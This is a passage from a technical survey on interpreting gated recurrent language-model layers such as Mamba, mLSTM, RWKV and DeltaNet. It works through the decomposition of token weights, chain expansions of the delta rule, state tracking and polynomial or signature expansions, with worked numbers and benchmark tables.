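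With 64 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000, the lists for a layer have 3.2 million entries, compared with 2.5 billion for one match table. Mamba-2 keeps the lists even with its convolution, because the convolution acts on $B_t$, $C_t$ and the content, but not on the step size. For the mLSTM, each entry is $\log\sigma(\tilde f)$, where $\tilde f$ is the forget gate before its sigmoid. Pöppel and colleagues sum these entries to compute the layer in parallel. No published work appears to have computed such lists from a trained language model to interpret it, so nobody knows how readable they would be.

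The effects of gate paths add in the log of a single path's weight, though not in the output. For example, lowering one decay from 0.5 to 0.1 shifts the log by $-1.61$, lowering another from 0.9 to 0.5 shifts it by $-0.59$, and doing both shifts it by $-2.20$. This works only for one source and one reader at a time, because an output sums over many sources and the log of a sum does not decompose this way.

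### Forgetting and writing share a number

In Mamba-2, a token's write strength is its step size and its log-decay is the step size times $a$, so each head's list of step sizes determines both. The full stop in the example clears the state, but the head also writes it with strength 3, 30 times the strength of an ordinary token. The token just before it is left with a weight of $0.1 \cdot e^{-3} \approx 0.005$, about 600 times less than the full stop. A head can clear its state without later tokens reading the full stop strongly only if the full stop has little content in that head's channels or a write vector that later tokens don't match.

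Mamba-3 loosens the tie by computing the rate $a$ from the input, so a token can cause strong forgetting with a moderate step size. Lahoti and colleagues found similar performance with and without this change and kept the change for consistency, which suggests that the tie does little harm to language modelling performance.

Its three-term recurrence also changes the write strength. Lahoti and colleagues give the weights as entries of a matrix, and factoring out the decays from one of these entries leaves, for any later token $t$, a write strength of

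$$\lambda_s\Delta_s + (1-\lambda_{s+1})\,\Delta_{s+1} .$$

How strongly a token is written to the state therefore also depends on the next token. This write strength is still easy to look up, because it is the sum of two entries, one from a list indexed by the token and one from a list indexed by its successor. If $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout, the token before the full stop gets a write strength of $0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55$ instead of 0.1. After the full stop, that token's weight is 0.077, roughly 15 times its weight in Mamba-2.

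The mLSTM has separate input and forget gates, so it has two separate lists. Beck and colleagues report that the input gate improves performance. They initialised the bias of this exponential gate at $-10$, which gives a gate value of about 0.00005, and most of the values inside the exponential stayed below zero during training. The gate therefore stayed mostly below one, so the models did not often write tokens with enormous weights.

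### When each state entry has its own decay

Mamba-1 and RWKV-6 do not separate so neatly. In Mamba-1, entry $n$ of a channel's state decays at its own rate $a_n$. Writing $\tau$ for the sum of the channel's step sizes after the source, the weight is

$$P_{ts} = \Delta_s \sum_{n} C_t[n]\,B_s[n]\; e^{a_n\tau} .$$

The exponential is now inside the sum over entries, so the sum no longer factors into match and retention. Suppose a channel has two entries with rates $-1$ and $-2$, and for some pair of tokens the products $C_t[n]B_s[n]$ are $1$ and $-1.5$. Dividing out the write strength leaves $e^{-\tau} - 1.5\,e^{-2\tau}$.

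| $\tau$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.32 | −0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The same two tokens have a negative weight when they are close together, almost zero weight at $\tau=0.4$, and a positive weight further apart, so how well they match depends on $\tau$. This is still manageable for a one-layer Mamba-1 without its convolution, because each channel has a family of match tables and a single number, the sum of step sizes, determines which table applies. In RWKV-6, each key channel computes its own decay at every token, so the match depends on one running total per key channel.

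Mamba-1 also has a separate pattern for every channel. Ali and colleagues count one inner matrix per state entry and channel. A layer of a small vision model with 384 channels therefore has $384N$ inner matrices, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. They also observe that only the step sizes and rates differ between the channels of a layer, so the thousands of patterns in a large layer use the same $N$ products of a read entry and a write entry. In a one-layer model without convolution, each product is an outer product of two vocabulary lists.

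To make the formula more readable, Ali and colleagues replace the softplus in the step size with a ReLU. Tokens whose step size comes from a negative input then drop out of the sum. In the full-stop example, ordinary tokens have a step size of 0.1, which comes from an input of about $-2.25$. A ReLU turns this input into zero, so ordinary tokens would cause no forgetting and the head would never write them to its state. The full stop's step size barely changes, from 3 to 2.95. The simplification is therefore useful for finding the tokens that clear a state, but it omits the slow decay caused by ordinary tokens. After 100 of them, the simplified formula retains a source token in full, whereas the true retention is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

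### Rotations add up like decays

In Mamba-3, each token also rotates pairs of state entries by angles that depend on the input. For one pair, let $\psi$ be the angle from the write vector to the read vector, and let $\Phi$ be the total angle by which the tokens after the source rotate the pair. The pair then contributes

$$|C_t|\,|B_s|\cos(\psi - \Phi), \qquad \Phi = \sum_{m=s+1}^{t} \Delta_m\theta_m$$

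to the match, where $|C_t|$ and $|B_s|$ are the lengths of the two vectors within that pair. So the rotations give a second sum with one term per token, and a one-layer model has a list from token to angle beside the list from token to log-decay.

For instance, a head could rotate one pair by half a circle at each quotation mark and leave it unchanged at other tokens. The sign of a source token's match would then be reversed only when an odd number of quotation marks come after it. The head would therefore treat tokens inside and outside the current quotation differently, which decay alone cannot do, because multiplying by a decay between 0 and 1 never changes a sign.

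As with separate decay rates, the drawback is that the match depends on many running totals at once, because each pair has its own total angle. The decay stays outside the sum because it is one number per head. All of this requires rotations that commute. For a general complex transition matrix, the angles no longer add, and *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post on the model's derivation, notes that decay and rotation do not separate.

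### How tokens compete

A softmax divides every weight by a sum over all the tokens the head can read. The weights are positive and add up to one, so an extra token with a high score always lowers the weights of the others. Mamba-2 has no such sum. A new token reduces the weight of everything before it by its decay, whether or not it matches anything later tokens read. Earlier tokens never reduce the weight of later ones.

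The exponential in the softmax also makes attention much sharper. A difference of 10 between two scores becomes a ratio of about 22,000 between two weights. In the recurrent layers, the weights of two equally strong and equally old writes are proportional to their matches, so they can differ by that ratio only if the matches do. An exponential input gate can produce such a ratio, but it is set when the layer writes the token, before the queries of later tokens are available. This is enough when the target of the search is fixed in advance. Pöppel and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which a model receives a reference vector first and must return the value attached to the most similar vector so far. An LSTM had difficulty replacing a stored value when a better match appeared, and exponential gates solved the problem.

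The mLSTM also has a denominator, the absolute value of the sum of its unnormalised weights, with a minimum of 1. It behaves quite differently from a softmax denominator because the match can be negative. For example, if two tokens have unnormalised weights of 2 and 1, their sum is 3 and their final weights are 0.67 and 0.33. If a third token then arrives with an unnormalised weight of $-2.5$ and a forget gate of 1, and the query is the same, the sum falls to 0.5. The minimum applies, so the final weights become 2, 1 and $-2.5$, triple what they were for the first two tokens.

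RWKV-4, an older version of RWKV, comes closer to a softmax. In the formula that Zimerman and colleagues analyse, each channel has positive weights that add up to one. But the exponents contain only the source token's key and a constant decay per token of distance, so the weights of past tokens relative to one another don't depend on the present token. The present token affects only its own weight and an output gate.

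| Layer | Does the match involve the present token? | Denominator | Signs of the weights | Effect of an extra token on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | yes | sum of exponentials | positive | lowers them |
| RWKV-4 | no | sum of exponentials, per channel | positive | lowers them |
| mLSTM, exponential input gate | yes | absolute value of the sum, at least 1 | either | lowers or raises them |
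| mLSTM, sigmoid input gate | yes | none | either | lowers them through the forget gate |
| Mamba-2 | yes | none | either | lowers them through the decay |

The fourth row shows a variant that Beck and colleagues built to run faster. It replaces the exponential input gate with a sigmoid and drops the denominator. At 1.4 billion parameters with eight heads, its perplexity was 13.21, compared with 13.22 for the original with the same implementation. Removing the denominator therefore does not seem to hurt language modelling at this scale, and without it each weight is the product of match, write strength and retention.

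Both versions still normalise each head's output afterwards. Without the small constant in the divisor ($10^{-6}$ by default), this would cancel any overall factor in the gates. For example, a lone token with a match and content of about 1 and an input gate of $e^{-10}$ produces an output of roughly 0.00005. Exact normalisation would scale this up to about 1, but the constant limits it to about 0.05. In tests on random inputs, both versions switched from suppressing the signal to passing it as the gate opened, and behaved identically after normalisation. Beck and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the normalisation takes part in the gating. Pure Mamba-3 models have no normalisation after the recurrence, so the absolute size of a weight directly affects the output.

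### Implicit attention

Most interpretability work on these weights has used them as a substitute for attention patterns. Ali and colleagues compute the matrix of all $P_{ts}$ for a given input and apply methods designed for transformers, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers to trace where information came from. Zimerman and colleagues include the rest of the block in the matrix, which improves the results. When they used the matrices of a small vision model to pick out the main object in an image, the full version classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the convolution reduced accuracy to 70.0%, and leaving out only the SiLU reduced it to 79.3%.

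These matrices show which inputs the model used on one text or image, but they are not yet a circuit. An entry of 0.04 may come from a poor match, a weak write or a full stop in between, and the matrix doesn't show which, or how the entry would change if we deleted the full stop. Rollout also averages the matrices of all the channels in a layer, which discards the differences in decay between them. For a one-layer Mamba-2 without convolution, we could work out both the cause of an entry and the effect of the deletion for any text by using the match table and the list of step sizes, because these come from the weights. From the second layer on, the vocabulary is not enough to list the step sizes, because the gates there also depend on what the first layer has written to the stream.

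## Transitions that erase by key: DeltaNet and RWKV-7

A Mamba-2 head can forget only by shrinking its whole state. As Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks*, this means it can't drop one outdated association without weakening all the others equally. Delta-rule layers can instead erase what the state holds under one key. Their transitions are matrices that do not commute, so a past token's weight no longer factors into match, write strength and retention. The weight still expands exactly into a sum over chains of tokens inside the layer.

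### The delta rule

The delta rule dates from 1960, and DeltaNet, a layer from 2021, applies it to a recurrent state. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found an efficient way to train DeltaNet on long texts. These papers use the transpose of the state in the template, $S_t = H_t^\top$, so transitions multiply it from the right. At each token, the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ of length one, a value $v_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. It then looks up what the state already holds under the new key, $S_{t-1}k_t$, removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of it, and writes the new value under the same key with weight $\beta_t$:

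$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top = S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. The "delta" in the name is the difference between the value the state returns for $k_t$ and the target value $v_t$.

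Suppose a head stores cities under a key for each person, and the text places Anna first in Rome and later in Paris. If the state only added new values, looking up Anna would return the sum of the values for Rome and Paris. With $\beta_t = 1$, the delta rule returns Paris alone. The transition $I - k_tk_t^\top$ is then a projection that erases what the head has stored along Anna's key and keeps what it has stored about people whose keys are orthogonal to hers.

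### Chains inside one layer

Unrolling the recurrence gives the weight with which token $t$ reads the value of token $s$:

$$P_{ts} = \beta_s\, k_s^\top \big(I - \beta_{s+1}k_{s+1}k_{s+1}^\top\big)\cdots\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)\, q_t .$$

Each bracket is a sum of two terms. Multiplying out means choosing one term from every bracket, which gives one product for each subset of the tokens from $s+1$ to $t$, or $2^{t-s}$ in all. The subset $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_r$ contributes

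$$(-1)^r\,\beta_s\beta_{m_1}\cdots\beta_{m_r}\;(k_s^\top k_{m_1})(k_{m_1}^\top k_{m_2})\cdots(k_{m_r}^\top q_t).$$

We can read this as a chain from $s$ to $t$ with $r$ stops. At each stop, the layer reads the part of an earlier value stored at its new key and writes it back with a minus sign. A purely additive state would have only the chain without stops, whose weight is $\beta_s k_s^\top q_t$.

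In the smallest case, an overwrite, two tokens have the same key, the query equals that key, and both write strengths are 1. The first value reaches the output by two chains, one without stops and one that stops at the second token. Their weights are $1$ and $-1$, so they cancel, and the output is the second value. If the keys overlap only partly, with an inner product of 0.6, and the query equals the first key, the output is a mixture in which the first value has weight $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ and the second has weight 0.6.

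A softmax attention layer has no such chains. It carries a value from $s$ to $t$ in one step, so a route through a third token needs a second layer. A single DeltaNet layer contains routes through any number of intermediate tokens, although they all carry the same content and differ only in weight.

With the keys, queries and write strengths fixed, the layer is linear in the values, like the gated layers with diagonal transitions. Here the keys also act as gates, since the key at a stop changes the weight of another token's value. The chains make these gate paths explicit. In a one-layer model without a convolution, deleting a token removes exactly the chains that start or stop at it. The effect of deleting two tokens may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because some chains stop at both.

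In such a model, we can tabulate every factor in a chain in advance, as in Mamba-2, but we also need a table of key-key matches. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes a short convolution after the query, key and value projections of Gated DeltaNet, the version with decay. The convolution enlarges the tables, as it does in Mamba-2.

### The training algorithm sums the same chains

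Listing $2^{t-s}$ chains is impossible for long texts, but adding them up is easy. For a text of $C$ tokens, let $L$ be the matrix with entries $L_{ij} = \beta_i k_i^\top k_j$ for $j < i$ and zeros elsewhere. To avoid processing tokens one by one, Yang, Wang and colleagues compute

$$T = (I + L)^{-1}\,\text{diag}(\beta).$$

All nonzero entries of $L$ lie below the diagonal, so $L^C = 0$, and the usual series for the inverse terminates:

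$$(I+L)^{-1} = I - L + L^2 - \dots \pm L^{C-1} .$$

Entry $(m,s)$ of $L^r$ is the sum over all chains that lead from $s$ to $m$ in exactly $r$ steps. Multiplying $T$ by the query-key matches, with later positions set to zero, adds the last step of each chain and gives the complete matrix of weights $P_{ts}$. (In the paper, the formula for a single entry omits the factor $\beta_s$, but the matrix formula includes it.)

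In the overwrite example, $L$ has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the inverse is $I - L$. Applying $T$ to the values gives $v_1$ for the first token and $v_2 - v_1$ for the second. DeltaNet therefore behaves like an additive layer that stores corrected values, each containing only what the state did not already hold under that key.

In training, the algorithm splits the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and passes the state from one chunk to the next. An analyst can instead treat a whole text as one chunk. The number of operations needed to compute the general inverse grows with the cube of the text's length, so Yang, Wang and colleagues do not train this way, but they suggest the resulting attention matrix could be useful for interpretability. Computing the inverse is practical for a text of 1,000 tokens, where the weight from the first token to the last is a sum of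 about $5\times10^{300}$ chains.

### Adding decay

DeltaNet has no quick way to clear its state, because each token erases at most one direction. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh propose, adds an input-dependent decay $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\big(I - \beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

As in Mamba-2, the decay factors out, so the weight $P_{ts}$ is the retention $\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t$ times the same sum of chains as in DeltaNet.

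The two kinds of forgetting seem to solve different problems. The table shows how accurately models with 1.3 billion parameters find one item in a long text.

| Layer | Forgetting | Passkey, 8K tokens | Number, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | decay | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| DeltaNet | delta rule | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | both | 91.8 | 92.2 |

These layers differ in more than their transitions, but *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison, with a control that removes only the delta correction and keeps the same state size, parameter count, gate projections and training recipe. The full layer scored 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points higher than the control on three retrieval tests.

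Kimi Delta Attention replaces the number $\alpha_t$ with a diagonal matrix $D_t$, which has a separate decay for each key channel. In the form that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes out, the transition is $D_t(I - \beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$, and it reduces to Gated DeltaNet's when all the decays are equal. Because $D_t$ does not commute with $k_tk_t^\top$, the decays stay inside the chains. The step from token $a$ to token $b$ becomes

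$$k_a^\top D_{a+1}\cdots D_b\, k_b ,$$

a match that weights each channel by how much of it survives between the two tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combine this layer with attention in a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. They have released the weights, so the delta rule is now available for study well beyond the scale of small research models.

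RWKV-7 changes the keys as well. With columns as vectors, its update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\text{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)^\top\big) + v_t\tilde k_t^\top .$$

The layer erases with the removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ and writes with the replacement key $\tilde k_t$, both computed from the same projection of the input. For the removal key, it multiplies each channel of the projection by a learned constant, which in practice ranges from about $-5.3$ to $9.4$, and then scales the result to length one. For the replacement key, it multiplies each channel by a factor that depends on $a_t$. A chain in RWKV-7 therefore starts by matching a replacement key with a later removal key, continues through successive removal keys, and ends at the receptance. Repeating a token does not fully overwrite its old value unless the removal and replacement keys point in the same direction.

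Peng and colleagues also keep every entry of the decay $w_t$ above $\exp(-e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.55$ for stable training. Decay alone therefore cannot clear the state at a single token, whereas in Mamba-2 it might do so at a full stop. Ten tokens with $w_t$ at its minimum would reduce an entry of the state to about 0.2% of its original value. Designers have continued to separate erasing from writing. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses different gates for the two, and *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) uses different addresses.

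### When short chains are enough

Expanding into chains helps an analyst only if a few short chains account for most of the weight, which small write strengths guarantee. In DeltaNet, keys and queries have length one, so no match exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the write strengths from token $s+1$ to token $t$ add up to $b$, the chains with $r$ stops total at most $\beta_s b^r/r!$. For $b = 0.1$, chains with two or more stops together contribute at most about $0.005\,\beta_s$.

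Nearly orthogonal keys also help, but only for a limited number of tokens. If $n$ later tokens have independent random keys in $d$ dimensions and a common write strength $\beta$, they multiply the direct match by $(1-\beta/d)^n$ on average. For $d = 128$, $\beta = 1$ and $n = 13$, this factor is 0.90, and the chains with at most one stop also sum to 0.90. For $n = 1{,}000$, the factor is about 0.0004, but it is the sum of terms that alternate in sign and reach 345 in magnitude.

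Repeated keys are worse. Suppose ten tokens after the source share its key, and the query equals that key. The table shows the source's weight, divided by $\beta_s$, when we include only chains with up to a given number of stops.

| $\beta$ of the later tokens | 0 stops | up to 1 | up to 2 | up to 3 | up to 4 | all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.351 | 0.349 |
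| 1 | 1 | −9 | 36 | −84 | 126 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, the later tokens overwrote the value. The chains obscure this simple description with large terms that cancel, so it is better to read the product of transitions directly in such cases.

Trained models could be in either regime. Tokens with a write strength near zero drop out of the chains, which would keep the chains short. But a head with 64 key dimensions can have at most 64 mutually orthogonal keys, and the SiLU before normalisation probably makes keys overlap more, because its output never falls below about $-0.28$. Peng and colleagues tested two-layer RWKV-7 models on recalling key-value pairs. The smallest, with 64 dimensions, recalled 98.4% with 64 pairs and 72.9% with 256, so interference became a problem when there were many more pairs than dimensions. Nobody seems to have published measurements of chain length in a trained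 language model.

### State tracking

Long chains are unavoidable in state tracking, where a model must work out the state of a system from a sequence of updates, such as the order of five cups after a series of swaps. The delta rule suits this task if $\beta_t$ can reach 2. At $\beta_t = 2$, the transition $I - 2k_tk_t^\top$ is a reflection, which reverses the sign of the state's component along $k_t$. If $k_t$ has the entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ in two places and zeros elsewhere, the reflection swaps those two key channels of the state. A head can then store an arrangement and perform one swap per token.

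The usual range of $\beta_t$ rules this out. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some transition has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. DeltaNet's eigenvalues are 1 and $1-\beta_t$, so it needs a $\beta_t$ above 1. They therefore double $\beta_t$, which extends the range of eigenvalues from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ without extra computation.

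A one-layer model can count modulo 3 only if some transition has a complex eigenvalue. A single reflection has only real eigenvalues, but two reflections whose keys are 60 degrees apart combine into a rotation by 120 degrees. Grazzi and colleagues show that two layers of reflections can add modulo any number. They also prove that models whose transitions are products of enough such matrices can recognise every regular language, meaning every language a finite-state machine can recognise. In the worst case, the number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the number of states.

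To test the change, they trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and evaluated them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, with accuracy scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | With brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba (diagonal) | $[0,1]$ | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
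| Mamba (diagonal) | $[-1,1]$ | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | $[0,1]$ | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | $[-1,1]$ | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Negative eigenvalues were enough for both models to solve parity, but only DeltaNet came close to solving modular arithmetic. Arithmetic with brackets is not a regular language, so the theorems do not cover it.

A second experiment used permutations of five elements. When every input was a swap or left the order unchanged, one layer of the extended DeltaNet learned the task fully, while five layers of the original worked only slightly beyond the training length. With arbitrary permutations, no model got whole sequences right even at length 30. Such a permutation can require four swaps, and DeltaNet makes only one per token. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let a five-layer extended model work up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

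For RWKV-7, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer can track permutations of five elements and that a constant number of layers can recognise any regular language. The proof relies on the transition being able to copy one part of the state to another, which the original delta rule cannot do. In tests on three groups of 60 elements each, RWKV-7 needed fewer layers to exceed 95% accuracy than transformers, Mamba and S4, but slightly more than classical nonlinear recurrent networks. The released RWKV-7 language models use only part of the possible range of negative eigenvalues, because training was otherwise unstable. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet with a wider range of eigenvalues at up to 1.3 billion parameters without this instability. The wider range slightly worsened validation perplexity but improved perplexity on code and mathematics.

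Chains describe this kind of computation badly, as parity shows. If every 1 in the input reflects the state along the same key, ten 1s leave the state unchanged. In the expansion, the chains with seven stops sum to $-15{,}360$, while all the chains together sum to 1. The individual transitions are much easier to interpret, since each reflection flips the sign of the state's component along that key.

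### Attribution through the delta rule

There appears to be little interpretability work on these layers. *DeltaTrace* (2026) is an attribution method for reasoning models, some of which contain Gated DeltaNet layers. It compares the activations on a text with reference activations and traces the difference in the output back through the memory updates to the input tokens. At each update it assigns shares of this difference to the value, the key and the two gates, so a token can get credit for erasing something as well as for writing it. The fixed-gate expansion gives no credit for erasing. However, each set of DeltaTrace scores applies to one text and one reference, and the method does not produce tables from the weights.

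## Expanding the gates as polynomials and iterated sums

An analyst who fixes the gates has to record them again for every text, and loses the effects of the tokens that set them. Instead, the analyst can write each gate as a function of the input and multiply everything out. Each term is then a product of inputs times a coefficient that depends only on the weights, and the expansion covers gate paths as well as value paths. The expansion is exact and short for some gated layers, but for Mamba it has an enormous number of terms, some of which add up to something simple.

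### Gated convolutions and linear attention

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built the H3 layer, a forerunner of Mamba, from two time-invariant recurrences and two multiplications. The layer projects its input linearly to a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In one channel, the output is

$$y_t = q_t\sum_{j\le t}\psi_{t-j}\,v_j\sum_{i\le j}\varphi_{j-i}\,k_i .$$

The kernels $\varphi$ and $\psi$ of the two recurrences are the same for every text. Multiplying out gives one term $q_t v_j k_i$ for each pair of positions $i \le j$, with the coefficient $\psi_{t-j}\varphi_{j-i}$. The output is thus a polynomial of degree three for a text of any length.

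Without normalisation and MLPs, a one-layer model of this kind would again have exact tables over the vocabulary. Each channel needs four lists, three giving each token's strength as a query, key and value, and one giving the channel's effect on each logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each channel's lists contain 200,000 numbers, which generate a table with about $6\times10^{18}$ entries, one for each combination of three input tokens and one output token.

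The products let the layer compare tokens. In an associative recall task, the correct output after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is "2". Fu and colleagues describe how a single layer can recall one pair, such as "a 2". The key is nonzero only at "a", and $\varphi$ shifts it by one position, so $v_jk_{j-1}$ is nonzero only for a token that follows an "a". The kernel $\psi$ keeps that product in memory, and the query passes it to the output when the current token is "a". Two-layer H3 models scored 99.8% on the task, compared with 86.0% for two-layer S4D models, whose recurrences have no such products.

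*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the pattern to any number of steps. A Hyena layer of order $N$ alternates $N$ fixed convolutions with $N$ multiplications by linear projections of the input, so its output has degree $N+1$ in the input. H3 is the case $N=2$.

Linear attention without decay is also cubic, provided that it leaves out the usual denominator and applies no nonlinear function to queries and keys:

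$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t}\big(x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\big)\,W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

In a one-layer model with no softmax, an earlier token changes a logit by the product of its entries in the QK and OV circuits. These two circuits, from the 2021 transformer framework, therefore describe the layer completely, without freezing attention patterns.

Layers that expand this neatly are worse at recall than attention. *Zoology* (2023) compares attention with gated convolutions, including H3, Hyena and an early RWKV, at 70 to 360 million parameters. On average, 82% of the gap in perplexity came from tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, such as a surname after a first name. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (2.41 against 3.43). In a synthetic recall task with many queries, the gated convolutions needed a width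 at least equal to the length of the text to exceed 90% accuracy, whereas attention exceeded it at every length up to 512 with a width of 64.

### Multiplying out the transitions

With input-dependent transitions, the simplest case has one state entry, content $x_t$, and a transition that is a constant plus a multiple of the input, $A_t = a + bx_t$. Starting from an empty state, three steps of $h_t = A_th_{t-1} + x_t$ give

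$$h_3 = a^2x_1 + ab\,x_1x_2 + ab\,x_1x_3 + b^2x_1x_2x_3 + a\,x_2 + b\,x_2x_3 + x_3 .$$

Three tokens give seven terms, one for each non-empty set of tokens. The earliest token in a set supplies the content, and the others act through their transitions. In general, $t$ tokens give $2^t-1$ terms. A set with earliest token $s$ and $r$ later tokens has the coefficient $b^r a^{t-s-r}$.

Let $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, and let the inputs be 2, −1 and 1.

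| Source of the content | Tokens acting through transitions | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $a^2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | $ab\,x_1x_2$ | −0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | $ab\,x_1x_3$ | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | $b^2x_1x_2x_3$ | −0.08 |
| 2 | none | $a\,x_2$ | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | $b\,x_2x_3$ | −0.2 |
| 3 | none | $x_3$ | 1 |

The total is 0.72. Fixing the gates merges the first four rows into one contribution of 0.42 from token 1, and the next two into −0.7 from token 2. With the gates fixed, setting the second input to zero would raise the output by 0.7, to 1.42. The actual value is 1.70. The missing 0.28 comes from the two terms in which token 2 only shrinks what token 1 wrote, both of which the polynomial lists.

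Control theory has long used expansions of this form. A Volterra series writes a system's output as a convolution of its input, plus a weighted sum over products of the input at two times, then three, and so on. Each order has its own fixed kernel, and a time-invariant layer has only the first. If the state and the input are vectors and $A_t = A_0 + \sum_i x_t[i]A_i$, the coefficients become products of matrices. For constant write and read weights, the product of input $j$ at time $s$ and input $i$ at a later time $m$ has the coefficient

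$$C\,A_0^{\,t-m}A_i\,A_0^{\,m-s-1}B_j ,$$

where $B_j$ is the column of the write matrix for input $j$. The continuous-time version is the Chen–Fliess series, in which integrals over ordered times replace the sums over ordered sets of tokens. (The chains inside a DeltaNet layer are a similar expansion, except that their keys and write strengths are recorded values.)

### Signatures

Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, use such a series to work out what a gated recurrence can compute. They treat the layer as a linear controlled differential equation,

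$$dZ_t = \sum_i A_i Z_t\, d\omega^i_t + B\, d\xi_t ,$$

in which two paths computed from the text drive the state $Z$. The path $\omega$ drives the transitions and $\xi$ supplies the content. For a Mamba channel, $\omega$ is the running total of step sizes. To get from Mamba to this equation, they replace the softplus with a ReLU, let the steps become very small, so that $e^{\Delta a}$ becomes $1+\Delta a$, and keep the read vector constant. The last simplification removes the match between the present token and earlier ones.

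The signature of a path is the collection of its iterated integrals. At the first level, it gives the total change of each coordinate. At the second, it contains for each pair of coordinates the integral

$$S^{(i,j)} = \int_{u<v} d\omega^i_u\, d\omega^j_v ,$$

which measures how far changes in coordinate $i$ precede changes in coordinate $j$. Suppose the first coordinate rises by 1 and the second does so afterwards. Then $S^{(1,2)}=1$ and $S^{(2,1)}=0$. In the opposite order the two values swap, although the total changes stay the same. Level $n$ has one integral for each sequence of $n$ coordinates.

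If the state starts empty, the solution of the equation is

$$Z_t = \sum_i\sum_{I} A_IB_i\int_0^t S^{(I)}_{s,t}\,d\xi^i_s ,$$

where $I$ runs over all sequences of coordinates and $A_I$ is the product of the matrices it names. The weights appear only in $A_IB_i$ and the text only in the integrals. A path expansion needs this kind of separation. But the sum is infinite, and its variables are the totals of gate values, which are themselves nonlinear functions of the tokens.

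Diagonal transitions lose information about order. When the matrices commute, $S^{(1,2)}$ and $S^{(2,1)}$ have the same coefficient, so only their sum affects the output, and that sum is the product of the two total changes. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove the general statement. With dense matrices, the weight on content written at time $s$ can approximate any continuous function of the gate path from $s$ to $t$. With diagonal ones, it can depend only on the total change $\omega_t-\omega_s$. In Mamba each channel has a single total, and its level-$n$ integral is $\tau^n/n!$, where $\tau$ is the sum of the step sizes after the source. The series then adds up to

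$$\sum_n \frac{a^n\tau^n}{n!} = e^{a\tau} ,$$

the retention factor of Mamba-2. Expanding it would turn one readable exponential into infinitely many terms.

Bloch, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature*, leave the exponential unexpanded. They define a signature in which every increment decays as a clock advances. They show that each Mamba-1 channel and each Mamba-2 head converts exactly to the first level of this signature, with accumulated step size as the clock. The gates remain inside the clock and the driving path, so the conversion restates the fixed-gate sum without expanding the gates in terms of the tokens.

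Stacking layers recovers the lost order. If one layer keeps a running total of the first coordinate, the next can multiply that total by each change in the second coordinate and add up the results, which gives $S^{(1,2)}$. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that long enough chains of diagonal layers can approximate everything that a dense layer can. They also trained models to predict areas and volumes built from such iterated integrals. Two stacked Mamba recurrences did better than one, and adding a nonlinear function between them did not improve the results further. A dense recurrence with random, untrained matrices did well with only a trained linear readout. If random transitions suffice, a model that can compute an ordered quantity may have no recognisable structure in its transition matrices to interpret.

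### How high the degree goes

Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*, turn a Mamba layer into an actual polynomial in its inputs. They replace the softplus and the exponential with polynomials, and drop the step size from the write weight. For the proof they also reduce the input to one number per token and the transition to a multiple of that number, $A_t = \delta x_t$. The last output is then

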